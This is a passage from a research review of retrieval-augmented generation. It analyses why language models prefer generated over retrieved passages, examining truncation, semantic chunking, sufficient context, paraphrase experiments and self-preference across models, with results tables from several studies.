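Both models still preferred the generated passage when it was cut to be as unfinished as the retrieved one. They chose it in between 61% and 78% of the decided cases, although it was wrong every time. The lack of an ending therefore can't be the only disadvantage of retrieved passages.

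### What else differed between the versions

Tan and colleagues wanted to keep similarity to the question constant, so they used only questions where the three versions' BERTScores differed by less than 0.05. That tolerance is too wide, because the average gap between a whole generated passage and a retrieved one on Natural Questions is only about 0.02. Two versions could differ by more than twice that and still pass. Tan and colleagues report that a tolerance of 0.005, which would be a strict control, led to the same conclusions, but they don't give the scores.

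The experiment's cleanest result is for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. The whole and sentence-cut versions both averaged 0.873, and their average lengths differed by a tenth of a word, yet DiffGR fell by a third.

Llama 2 13B's whole passages were somewhat more similar to the question than its sentence-cut ones. On TriviaQA, the average similarity was 0.891 for whole passages, 0.883 for sentence-cut passages and 0.863 for retrieved passages. Cutting therefore also removed about a quarter of the generated passages' similarity advantage over the retrieved ones on TriviaQA, and about a sixth on Natural Questions. This loss of similarity could explain some of Llama 2 13B's large falls.

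The similarity check also changed the mix of questions in the test by excluding 25% to 44% of the cases that had passed the closed-book filter. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the remaining cases showed a stronger preference for generated context, with a DiffGR of 0.75 for whole passages, compared with 0.68 across all 457 filtered cases. The 35% fall might be smaller or larger on a more typical set.

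A more serious problem is that the whole and cut versions come from different instructions. A model aiming for 100 words may choose different facts from one aiming for 250. In the sentence-cut passage about the Siegfried Line, the line takes its name from Kaiser Wilhelm II, whom the Allies supposedly called "Siegfried". In the whole version it takes its name from a mythical hero, which is far more believable. A reader that preferred the whole version might be responding to its plausibility rather than its completeness.

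The two instructions might even produce different answers to the same question. The comparison would then change both how complete the passage is and which wrong answer competes with the right one. Tan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

A passage's conclusion can also help by repeating the main claim, which has little to do with completeness. In the Siegfried Line example, only the whole version ends by repeating the claim that the Allies used the name Westwall. Short texts often end this way, so the whole passages may have benefited from repetition. In the tests by Li and colleagues, repetition made models more likely to adopt a claim. The similarity check scores only the closest sentence, so it can't detect repetition.

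A better test would compare three versions of the same passage, starting with the complete original. The second version could replace the last sentence with one of the same length that adds a detail but leaves the text unfinished. The third could end by concluding the passage without mentioning the answer. If readers preferred the third version to the second, completeness itself would be the likely cause.

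The experiment could also underestimate the importance of completeness. The cut passages lose only their endings, so they keep the opening, where the model introduces the subject and, in this example, states its answer. A retrieved passage from the middle of an article also lacks the text that came before it, and the experiment doesn't reproduce that loss.

The test left the retrieved passages unchanged. The results suggest that models favor a generated passage less when its ending is missing, but having an ending might not help a retrieved passage as much. Researchers could check this by comparing Wikipedia articles that fit into 100 words uncut with equally long pieces of longer articles that give the same answer.

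### Cutting documents in better places

Tan and colleagues conclude that retrieval systems need ways of dividing documents that preserve semantic completeness. Many researchers have tried to develop such methods, usually called semantic chunking. These methods try to split documents where the topic changes rather than after a fixed length. If unfinished passages seriously hinder the models that read them, semantic chunking should improve the models' answers.

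It often doesn't. Qu, Bao and Tu (2024), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, compared three methods:

1. Group a fixed number of consecutive sentences, with some overlap between passages.
2. Start a new passage wherever two neighbouring sentences differ enough in meaning.
3. Group sentences that are similar in meaning, even if they aren't next to each other.

All three methods keep sentences whole, so the comparison is about meaning alone. GPT-4o mini answered questions from five sets of documents, using the five best passages for each question. The average BERTScores of its answers never differed by more than 0.01 between methods. Qu and colleagues found that the retrieved passages often contained the same key sentences whichever method had produced them.

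BERTScore measures accuracy only roughly, since an answer with one wrong name can still score well. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, also used exact match, on Natural Questions with Ministral 8B as the reader. They gave the model the same total amount of text for each method of splitting it into passages. Passages made of whole sentences did as well as passages grouped by meaning, up to about 5,000 tokens of input. Passages cut at a fixed number of tokens did worse.

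This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the truncation experiment, where finishing the last sentence made little difference but finishing the text made a large one. The two experiments can't be compared directly, because Bennani and Moslonka changed what the retriever had to search as well as what the reader saw. They suggest that whole sentences helped both the retriever and the reader. Their passages grouped by meaning also weren't finished texts, because the method joins neighbouring sentences that are similar enough and stops at a size limit.

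Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Document Segmentation Matters for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report results that allow a rough separation of the two effects. They divided all of English Wikipedia in several ways and tested two readers, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their own method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini writes a summary of the article.
2. A program scores how similar each sentence is to the summary.
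3. Neighbouring sentences go into the same passage as long as they are all above the article's average score, or all below it.

The table shows how often the first five passages contained the right answer on Natural Questions, followed by the readers' exact match scores, all in percent:

| Where the passages begin and end | Answer found, Natural Questions | Qwen, Natural Questions | Llama 3, Natural Questions | Qwen, TriviaQA | Llama 3, TriviaQA |
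|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 48.3 | 38.6 | 40.1 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| 100 words, keeping sentences whole | 60.7 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| Changes of meaning between sentences | 59.4 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 63.3 |
| Guided by the summary | 61.0 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |

The original paragraphs are the most natural units in the table, and they gave the lowest scores. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models read the paragraphs, because the retriever found the right answer much less often.

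The second and fourth rows are more useful to compare. The retriever found the answer about equally often in both, yet the summary-guided passages raised Qwen's score on Natural Questions by 2.8 points and Llama 3's by 1.0. With twenty passages instead of five, the gains were 3.2 and 2.2 points, even though the retriever did slightly worse. The readers seem to have made better use of passages that stayed on one subject. However, Wang, Gao and colleagues didn't fix the length of these passages, so a difference in the amount of text may have contributed to the gains.

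Other recent results are just as mixed:

- *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found an advantage for semantic chunking, with an F1 score of 0.76 compared with 0.72 for the best fixed length, but on only 40 questions.
- *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) reports a median answer score near 0.65 both for fixed-length cutting and for a method that follows the structure of the text. Grouping sentences by topic scored 0.40.
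- *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) tested how well eight methods work for retrieval and found that the expensive ones rarely gave consistent gains.
- *HiChunk* (2026), which uses a specially trained model to organise a document into levels, reports better performance for the whole system.

Better cutting therefore seems to improve ordinary question answering by a few points at most. This doesn't contradict the truncation experiment, because none of these studies placed a complete passage with a different answer next to the retrieved ones. A reader may answer well from a fragment when no other passage gives a different answer, as the readers in the conflict test did.

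### Unfinished text and missing information

Cutting a document can harm a passage by removing its ending or by removing information a reader needs to answer the question. Only the second makes the question harder in principle.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. The answer must follow from the context without specialised knowledge from elsewhere, but it doesn't have to be true.

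A text can be complete without being sufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is a complete sentence, but it doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. An unfinished text can also be sufficient, like the retrieved passage about the Siegfried Line, which gives the right answer well before it breaks off.

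Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether contexts were sufficient, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Checking only whether the context contained an accepted answer agreed with the labels on 81%. When they cut the retrieved text from 10,000 tokens to 6,000, the share of sufficient contexts stayed almost unchanged on three question sets. Cutting it to 2,000 reduced the share modestly. These inputs are much longer than a 100-word passage, but the results show that a text can lose much of its length and still contain what a reader needs.

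Very short passages are more likely to lose the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore checks, before any retrieval, whether the answer is still intact after a program cuts documents into pieces of 80 to 140 tokens.

The conflict test partly guards against insufficient passages, because it keeps a question for AIR only if the reader answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone. But models can also answer correctly from insufficient context, and did so 35% to 62% of the time in tests by Joren and colleagues. Most of these answers probably came from parametric knowledge, and the closed-book filter should remove such cases from the truncation experiment. However, some correct answers remained even when Joren and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer with no context.

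In one example from Joren and colleagues, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes the game and separately mentions that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it doesn't connect the two, so a model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. They call this a fragment.

Some retrieved passages in AIR may work in the same way. The reader fills a gap in the retrieved passage from its own knowledge and answers correctly, but when it has both passages, it follows the generated one because that one has no gap. The apparent preference for finished texts would then partly be a preference for sufficient ones. Researchers could check this by labelling the retrieved passages with Joren and colleagues' method. If the preference for generated passages were equally strong when both passages were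 sufficient, missing information would not be the cause.

Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a context is insufficient if its information is contradictory, so two passages that are each sufficient alone can be insufficient together. In the conflict test, the ideal response would then be to decline to answer or ask for more information, but the test's instruction doesn't allow either.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

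If readers discount unfinished passages, they should be less confident when part of the evidence is gone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, removed about half of the sentences from the evidence for each question and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence level. The questions came from TriviaQA, the science set SciQ and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 questions from each set:

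| Question set | Accuracy: no evidence | Accuracy: half | Accuracy: all | Confidence: half | Confidence: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 73.0% | 82.0% | 91.5% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| TriviaQA | 94.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| GSM8K | 24.0% | 77.4% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.1% |

Accuracy fell most where GPT-4o depended most on the evidence. It hardly changed on TriviaQA, where the model could answer nearly all of the questions without it. Confidence fell only slightly on all three datasets. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, but its confidence fell by only three. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

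This is weak evidence against the idea that models recognise incomplete text and trust it less. The models seem to use whatever text they are given. But removing sentences takes away information as well as structure, and the test didn't include a second passage. When another passage gives a different answer, a small loss of confidence in a fragment might be enough to change which one the model chooses.

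Two studies from 2026 compared short and long inputs while trying to keep the necessary evidence in both. One of them, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found large differences between models. GPT-4.1 answered 9 to 34 percentage points more questions correctly from a long, randomly sampled body of text than from a compact set of retrieved passages that also contained the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did better with the long text too, by up to 25 points, while GPT-5 did about equally well with either.

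In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), all three models did better with compact evidence than with the full text on specially constructed examples. The reverse was true on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several articles. The compact evidence on HotpotQA may have been insufficient, since better retrieval or retrieving more text could improve the answers.

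These results suggest that some models benefit from text around the evidence, while others, even from the same company, don't. They don't show that a passage needs an ending. The inputs in the first study were tens of thousands of tokens long, and a random sample wouldn't reliably restore the sentences that originally surrounded a retrieved passage.

### The same facts, whole or in pieces

An experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closer to the missing half of the truncation test. It uses StrategyQA, which provides several human-written facts for each question. The researchers normally merged these facts into one piece of evidence and set it against another piece that supported the opposite answer. In this experiment, they gave ChatGPT the facts as separate items and left the opposing evidence intact.

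When the evidence ChatGPT had previously followed was split into pieces, it switched to the intact evidence in 38.2% of examples. The facts were the same, so missing information can't explain the change. The number of items can't easily explain it either, because models in the same study generally favoured the side with more pieces of evidence.

It's hard to tell how much of the 38.2% is due to splitting up the facts. Xie and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT would have switched if they had rerun the same question with the evidence in a new random order. Order alone had a considerable effect on this question set, with ChatGPT keeping its original answer in 59.5% of cases when the supporting evidence came first and 42.2% when it came second.

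The type of question also matters. StrategyQA questions usually can't be answered from a single fact, so a model has to combine several. In the conflict test, one sentence of the retrieved passage often contains the whole answer, and that sentence stays intact when the passage's ending is missing.

Xie and colleagues also tested a much larger reduction, replacing a passage with just the answer it supported. On PopQA, ChatGPT followed the passage that contradicted its original answer in 56.7% of cases, but this fell to 18.8% when only the passage's answer was given. When the researchers instead shortened the evidence that agreed with ChatGPT's original answer, ChatGPT followed it in 43.9% of cases, about the same as the 42.7% before shortening.

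A model may therefore need a complete passage mainly when the passage's answer differs from the model's closed-book answer. In the truncation experiment, neither passage agreed with the reader's closed-book answer, which may have made the readers more sensitive to missing text. Cutting off the end of a generated passage might change very little when the passage repeats an answer the model already gives with high confidence.

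## Comparisons that hold the content fixed

A passage that a model writes for a question differs from a Wikipedia passage in its facts and answer as well as its wording. If readers favour model-written prose for its style, they should still favour it when a model has only reworded human-written text. Several studies have tested this by having a model rewrite existing text, which is meant to keep the information the same.

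### Rewording a passage without seeing the question

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO, each with a human-written passage containing the answer. They built the material as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B each rewrote every passage in their own style, with instructions to keep the same information.
2. The models invented a false answer with the same structure as the true one, such as a different date.
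3. The researchers made two copies of every passage, one with the true answer and one with the false answer.

Each question then had six passages, a true and a false one from each of the three writers.

The rewriting instruction didn't include the question, so the models couldn't tailor the passage to it. For example, both paraphrases of the *Bat Out of Hell* passage still give the release date in the second sentence, and neither repeats the question or moves the date closer to the album's name.

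Paraphrasing did make the text measurably more predictable. On Natural Questions, the human passages had an average perplexity (lower means more predictable) of 36.1 under GPT-2, an older language model, compared with 24.7 for GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 19.4 for Llama 2's. The paraphrases therefore differed from the human passages in a way that a reader model sensitive to style could respond to.

The content was not perfectly fixed. GPT-3.5's paraphrase adds that the album "quickly became a sensation", which the original doesn't mention, and Llama 2's passages for MS MARCO averaged 96.5 words, compared with 68.5 for the originals. Other research suggests that this drift is common. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models consistently alter the meaning of human essays when revising them, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how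 rewriting distorts the certainty of scientific and medical text. Chen and colleagues did check the rewritten passages for truthfulness, and drift matters less when the answer is a name or a date, but a paraphrase could still be a little more assertive than its source.

### When both passages give the same answer

The reader saw two passages, answered the question and named the passage it had used. Chen and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. The table covers pairs where both passages are true or both are false. The fourth column gives the same measurement for only the false pairs. All figures are percentages.

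| Reader and question set | Other passage by | Chose own passage | Chose own, both false | Chose first passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Human | 56.8 | 64.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 | 49.0 | 62.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | Human | 58.7 | 58.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | Llama 2 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 74.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | Human | 52.1 | 65.0 | 56.0 |
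| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | Human | 40.6 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 61.1 |

The readers chose their own passage in 41% to 59% of cases, and the first passage in 55% to 75%. Position therefore mattered more than authorship in most rows. Chen and colleagues conclude that models show no general self-preference when they answer from passages.

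A strong order effect can hide a moderate preference behind a score near 50%. As a simple model, suppose GPT-3.5 automatically chooses the first passage in some share of cases and ignores order in the rest. On MS MARCO, it chose the first passage 73.6% of the time when the other writer was human, which implies that the automatic share is 2 × 0.736 − 1, or about 47%. Because each pair appears in both orders, those cases split evenly between the two writers. GPT-3.5 chose its own passage 58.7% of the time overall, so under this model it must have chosen its own in about 66% of the remaining cases.

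Using the readers' own reports probably made the order effect larger, because when both passages give the same answer, a reader can name the first without changing its own answer. GPT-3.5's preference for the first passage was 72% in the table but 64% across all pairs of GPT-3.5 and human passages on Natural Questions, including those with different answers.

The false pairs fit the headline result least well. On Natural Questions, both readers chose their own false passage over someone else's more than 60% of the time. If the overall figures weight true and false pairs equally, GPT-3.5 chose its own true passage over the human one only about 49% of the time on this question set, and Llama 2 about 39%. The readers therefore seem to prefer their own text only when both passages are false.

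Chen and colleagues suggest that models tend to believe their own false information over other people's. Alternatively, a model may find a false answer more plausible if it invented that answer. The cause would then be agreement with the answer rather than the style of the text. It is also unclear why the effect is much weaker on MS MARCO, where the figures range from 50% to 58%.

### When only one passage is right

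Pairs with one true and one false passage are closest to the conflict test, and the answer shows which passage the reader followed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each reader chose the true passage.

| Reader and question set | Own passage false, human passage true | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 81.0 |
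| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | 67.3 | 68.0 |

A reader that favoured its own text would do much better when its own passage was the true one, but the difference in these figures is never more than 0.7 points. In another analysis in the same paper, which compares self-preference with factual accuracy, self-preference against human passages is between 45% and 58%, so authorship may have mattered somewhat more than the table suggests.

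In Tan and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed its own wrong passage about five times as often as the correct retrieved one. But here, the same model on the same question set chose the correct human passage more than twice as often as its own wrong paraphrase.

Part of the contrast comes from how often the readers could answer without a passage. Chen and colleagues asked each question five times without one, and GPT-3.5 was right all five times on 44% of Natural Questions. In the conflict test, the model had just written a false passage about the subject, so it probably could have answered correctly by itself less often. Chen and colleagues also report that, on questions it never answered correctly by itself, GPT-3.5 chose the true passage 59% of the time across all combinations of writers. This is well below its overall rate of 71%, but it is still far from consistently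 following model-written text.

A swapped answer can also be easier to detect than a model's natural error. If someone changed the date in the *Bat Out of Hell* passage to 2006, it would contradict the statement that *Rolling Stone* ranked the album among the greatest in 2003. When a model writes a passage from a mistaken belief, the details tend to fit the mistake. One result suggests that contradictions like the one in the example helped Llama 2 identify the true passage. On Natural Questions, it chose the true passage in 75% of cases when it never knew the answer, but in only 58% when it sometimes did. Knowledge can't explain why it did better when it knew less, though chance or differences between the questions might.

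### Ratings that favour paraphrases

Some systems use a model to score retrieved passages before the reader sees them, a step called reranking. Chen and colleagues imitated this by having each model rate one passage at a time from 1 to 5 for how suitable it was for answering the question. These are the average ratings:

| Model and question set | Human passage, true | Own passage, true | Own passage, false |
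|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 3.27 | 3.34 | 3.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 2.90 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 3.44 | 3.46 | 3.04 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | 3.34 | 3.57 | 3.34 |

GPT-3.5 rated its own true passages about the same as the human ones and its false passages lower. On Natural Questions, however, Llama 2 rated its own passages higher than human ones even when its own contained the wrong answer. It also rated GPT-3.5's true paraphrases 0.44 points higher than the human passages, so this isn't just a preference for its own writing.

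The length of the passages may explain why the gap was so much larger on Natural Questions. Every human passage in that set is exactly 100 words long, which suggests they were cut from Wikipedia in the standard way, whereas the MS MARCO passages vary in length. A model that rewrites a cut passage will probably repair the broken sentences at its edges, and Llama 2 may have rated the repaired text as more suitable. If so, the repair didn't affect which passage it used. When Llama 2 had to answer from two true passages, it tended to choose the human one on both question sets.

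### The same comparison with other models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models, and they differ from each other. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended the study to TriviaQA and to GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mistral in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They again found no significant self-preference in answering, and the truth of a passage still strongly influenced the answers.

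*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) suggests the same thing, although it was a study of citations with a different purpose. The researchers had Llama 3 8B rewrite retrieved documents without adding or removing information. They then gave a reader ten documents, only one of which contained the answer, and had it answer with citations. In one condition, the document with the answer was a rewrite and the other nine were human originals. In the other, the document with the answer was the human original and the other nine were rewrites.

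On 500 questions from Natural Questions, Mistral 7B cited the right document 76.6% of the time when that document was a rewrite and 78.4% when it was the original. Llama 3 8B's figures were 69.2% and 71.0%, and GPT-4 scored 68.8% in both conditions. None of the models showed a preference for the rewritten text, not even Llama 3, which had written it.

Labels had a larger effect. Abolghasemi and colleagues labeled each document as written by a human or by a language model, and sometimes swapped the labels. All three readers cited the right document more often when it was labeled as human-written and the others as model-written than when the labels were reversed. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points on Natural Questions. This held whether a human or a model had actually written the documents. The passages in the conflict test have no such labels, so the finding doesn't explain that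 test's results, but it does make a general trust in machine-written text a less likely cause.

### Fourteen versions of the same documents

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, changed far more than the wording of retrieved pages. They took 2,391 questions from a version of Natural Questions that links each answer to a Wikipedia page, and retrieved five pages for each question. If none of the five was known to contain the answer, which happened for 39% of the questions, they replaced the fifth with a page that was. They gave the five pages to a reader in one of fourteen versions, including the original text, paraphrases, summaries and short extracts.

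The four readers were open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged whether each answer was correct. Exact match would have penalized correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

For each version, Ross and colleagues also measured answer retention:

retention = answer-bearing documents that still contain an accepted answer / all answer-bearing documents

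For example, if a summary of the article on the Hindenburg Line left out that name, the document would no longer support the answer to the question about the Siegfried Line. The same judge model decided whether a document still supported the answer. Retention for the original text was 98.6% rather than 100%, perhaps because the researchers shortened very long pages or because the judge missed some answers.

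The table shows nine of the versions and, for comparison, how often the readers were right with no documents. All figures are percentages, and size is the average length relative to the original.

| Version | Size | Retention | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
| Paraphrase by Gemma 3 27B | 103.3 | 98.9 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.0 |
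| Paraphrase by Llama 3.3 70B | 105.3 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| List of single facts by Llama 3.3 70B | 121.2 | 98.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| About half of the words removed | 47.0 | 98.5 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Section summaries by Llama 3.3 70B | 28.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| Summary for the question by Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 75.5 |
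| Extract chosen by a neural ranking model | 3.5 | 74.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| Extract chosen by BM25 | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| No documents | – | – | 40.0 | 45.5 | 51.7 | 47.5 |

Paraphrasing the documents had almost no effect on the accuracy of Qwen, Gemma or Llama. Removing words until the text was incoherent lowered their accuracy by only two to four points, because nearly all the documents still contained the answer. The extracts chosen by BM25 left out the answer for almost half of the documents, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 21 points. The summaries written for the question were even shorter than those extracts, but accuracy with them was almost as high as with the original documents.

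Ross and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on answer retention, and that wording, structure and length matter little when retention is high. They add that earlier papers may have credited document-rewriting methods with gains that came from preserving the answer.

Accuracy fell less than retention did. For the BM25 extracts, retention dropped by 46 points and Qwen's accuracy by 21. A reader can still answer from its parametric knowledge, and sometimes one of the other four documents also contains the answer, which the retention measure doesn't count.

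The section summaries show that high retention isn't always enough. Those written by Llama 3.3 70B kept the answer in 94.4% of documents, but Llama 3.1 8B lost more than nine points when it read them. The question-specific summaries kept the answer only slightly more often, yet Llama 3.1 8B lost no points with them. Something else about the section summaries must have made them harder for Llama 3.1 8B to use, and having a larger Llama model write them evidently didn't help.

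Mistral Nemo doesn't fit the account either. It scored 73.9% with the original documents, six to seven points below the other readers, and several of the shorter versions improved its results even though they preserved fewer answers. It scored 84.8% when given only the document that contained the answer, and 80.8% when given five copies of that document, so length or repetition seems to cause part of the problem. But its accuracy with the lists of facts, the longest version, was about the same as with the originals. Ross and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

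They also acknowledge a basic limit of the design, which is that they didn't set retention but took whatever each rewriting method produced. The high-retention versions come close to a controlled comparison, because they preserve about the same share of answers but look very different. Among the low-retention versions, the effect of losing answers can't be separated from the effect of the format. Most versions also change several features at once. The questions need only one document each, and all the reader models are small. The same model judged both retention and accuracy, so it could have missed an answer in an awkward format on both measures.

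### Rewriting towards the question

The question-specific summaries are the version most like a generated passage because they are short, written by a model and aimed at the question. They didn't raise accuracy significantly for any reader. With the original documents, Qwen correctly answered 1,076 questions that it had got wrong without documents, and it got 88 wrong that it had got right without them. With the summaries, the numbers were 1,052 and 78. The summaries removed some misleading text but also some useful text.

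Li and colleagues report better results from a similar idea in *Align Documents to Questions*. They trained a small model to rewrite retrieved passages in the style of generated ones. To check the style, they measured how well a model predicts the question after reading a passage. Rewriting closed most of the gap between retrieved and generated passages on this measure. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scores, the average probability the model gave each token of the question was about 8% after a retrieved passage, 23% after a rewritten one and 26% after a generated one.

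Llama 3 8B's accuracy then rose from 42.6% to 44.6% on Natural Questions and from 67.6% to 68.5% on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, where a rewriter can join facts from several passages, it rose much more, from 30.3% to 38.4%.

These gains don't show that style alone helps, because the content changed too. The retrieved text didn't support 9.2% of the facts in the rewritten passages, so the rewriter sometimes added information. Li and colleagues also trained the rewriter only on rewrites that had led a reader to the correct answer, which favours keeping the answer in the passage. Even so, the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA were only one or two points, though rewriting made the passages almost as close to the question as generated ones.

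### Why these results can stand beside the conflict test

At first sight, the studies contradict Tan and colleagues. The conflict test found a strong preference for generated passages, while Chen and colleagues found little preference for a model's own paraphrases and Ross and colleagues found no gain from text that a model had rewritten. But a paraphrase shares only some of the features of a generated passage:

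| Feature | Paraphrase | Generated passage in the conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| In a model's wording | Yes | Yes |
| Written for the question | No | Yes |
| Answer comes from the model's own knowledge | No | Yes |
| Other details fit the wrong answer | Not always | Usually |

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models prefer a passage just because a model worded it, and mostly they did not. GPT-3.5, however, strongly preferred passages written from a question and its answer, even though all the passages compared had correct answers. This suggests that writing a passage for the question matters more than having a model word it, although Llama 2 showed no preference for passages written this way.

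The results of Ross and colleagues fit for another reason. They measured accuracy, and a reader can have a strong preference that doesn't affect its accuracy. A model rewrote all five documents in the paraphrase condition, and people wrote all five in the original condition. A reader that always follows model-written text when two passages disagree would score the same in both conditions, because its preference wouldn't favour any document over the others.

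Ross and colleagues found that text rewritten by a model doesn't make readers more accurate. They state that readers don't prefer such text, but they didn't measure preference. To do so, they would have had to put a paraphrased document beside an original one with a different answer, as Chen and colleagues did.

Their results suggest that competition between documents matters more than wording. Qwen scored 87.6% when it was given only the document containing the answer and 81.3% when it was given four others as well. This drop of about six points is far larger than any change that paraphrasing made.

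Together, the studies weaken the explanation that models prefer generated context because of its authorship or style. Reader models from several families showed little or no preference for a passage just because a model had worded it. The exceptions are GPT-3.5's mild preference for its own paraphrases on MS MARCO and the false pairs on Natural Questions, and both effects are weaker than the preference in the conflict test.

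The studies are also evidence against one version of the completeness explanation, in which readers can't make good use of broken text. Three of the four readers lost only a few points when half the words were missing. They might still favour a finished passage over a broken one when the two disagree, which is the situation Tan and colleagues created by cutting generated passages short.

Paraphrasing a passage barely changes its similarity to the question or its agreement with the model's knowledge. A more direct test would be to have the same model paraphrase the correct retrieved passages from the AIR half of the conflict dataset without seeing the question. Both passages would then be in the model's own wording. If the reader still followed the incorrect generated passage as often as before, wording could explain hardly any of its preference.

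## Own text or any model's text: comparisons across models

In the basic conflict test, each model read passages it had written. A model that follows such a passage might favour its own writing in particular or any model's writing. If models favoured only their own text, a hybrid system could avoid the problem by using one model to generate passages and another to read them. The own-model premium is a model's preference for its own text beyond the preference all models show for that text.

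### Four readers and four generators

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* also tests the four models on each other's passages. Each combination of reader and generator has its own set of conflict questions, built by the usual procedure. The table gives DiffGR on AIR, where the generated passage is always wrong, for questions that passed the closed-book filter. Scores for models reading their own text are in bold. GPT-4 read other models' passages only on Natural Questions, so it isn't included as a reader in the TriviaQA rows.

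| Reader and question set | Text by GPT-4 | Text by GPT-3.5 | Text by Llama 2 13B | Text by Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | **0.56** | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.60 | **0.68** | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.41 | 0.40 | **0.58** | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | **0.48** |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.59 | **0.63** | 0.62 | 0.69 |
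| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.40 | **0.61** | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.51 | **0.57** |

Every score is above zero, so every reader favoured every generator's false passages. GPT-4 followed its own passages in 78% of the decided cases and Llama 2 13B's passages in 67%. Using a different generator would therefore reduce the problem for GPT-4 but not remove it.

Three of the four readers favored their own text most on Natural Questions, but only Llama 2 7B did on TriviaQA. Some of these rankings mean little, because chance alone can move a Natural Questions score by 0.05 to 0.10 in either direction. For example, Llama 2 13B's scores of 0.58 for its own text and 0.57 for Llama 2 7B's are effectively equal.

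The clearest differences are between model families. Both Llama readers followed Llama passages much more often than GPT passages, and GPT-4 followed Llama passages less often than its own, but GPT-3.5 followed passages at similar rates whichever model generated them. Tan and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 7B favours the 13B model's text because the two models have very similar structures and training.

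The scores in a row also come from different questions. Before filtering, GPT-4 had 763 AIR questions with its own passages and 1,461 with Llama 2 13B's. Llama 2 13B probably gets many of the additional questions wrong when GPT-4 doesn't, so GPT-4 may reject the passages on those questions because it can detect the mistake. It is less likely to detect a mistake in its own passage, since the same weights produced it. A better test would give every generator the same wrong answer to write about and every reader the same questions.

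### Measuring the own-model premium

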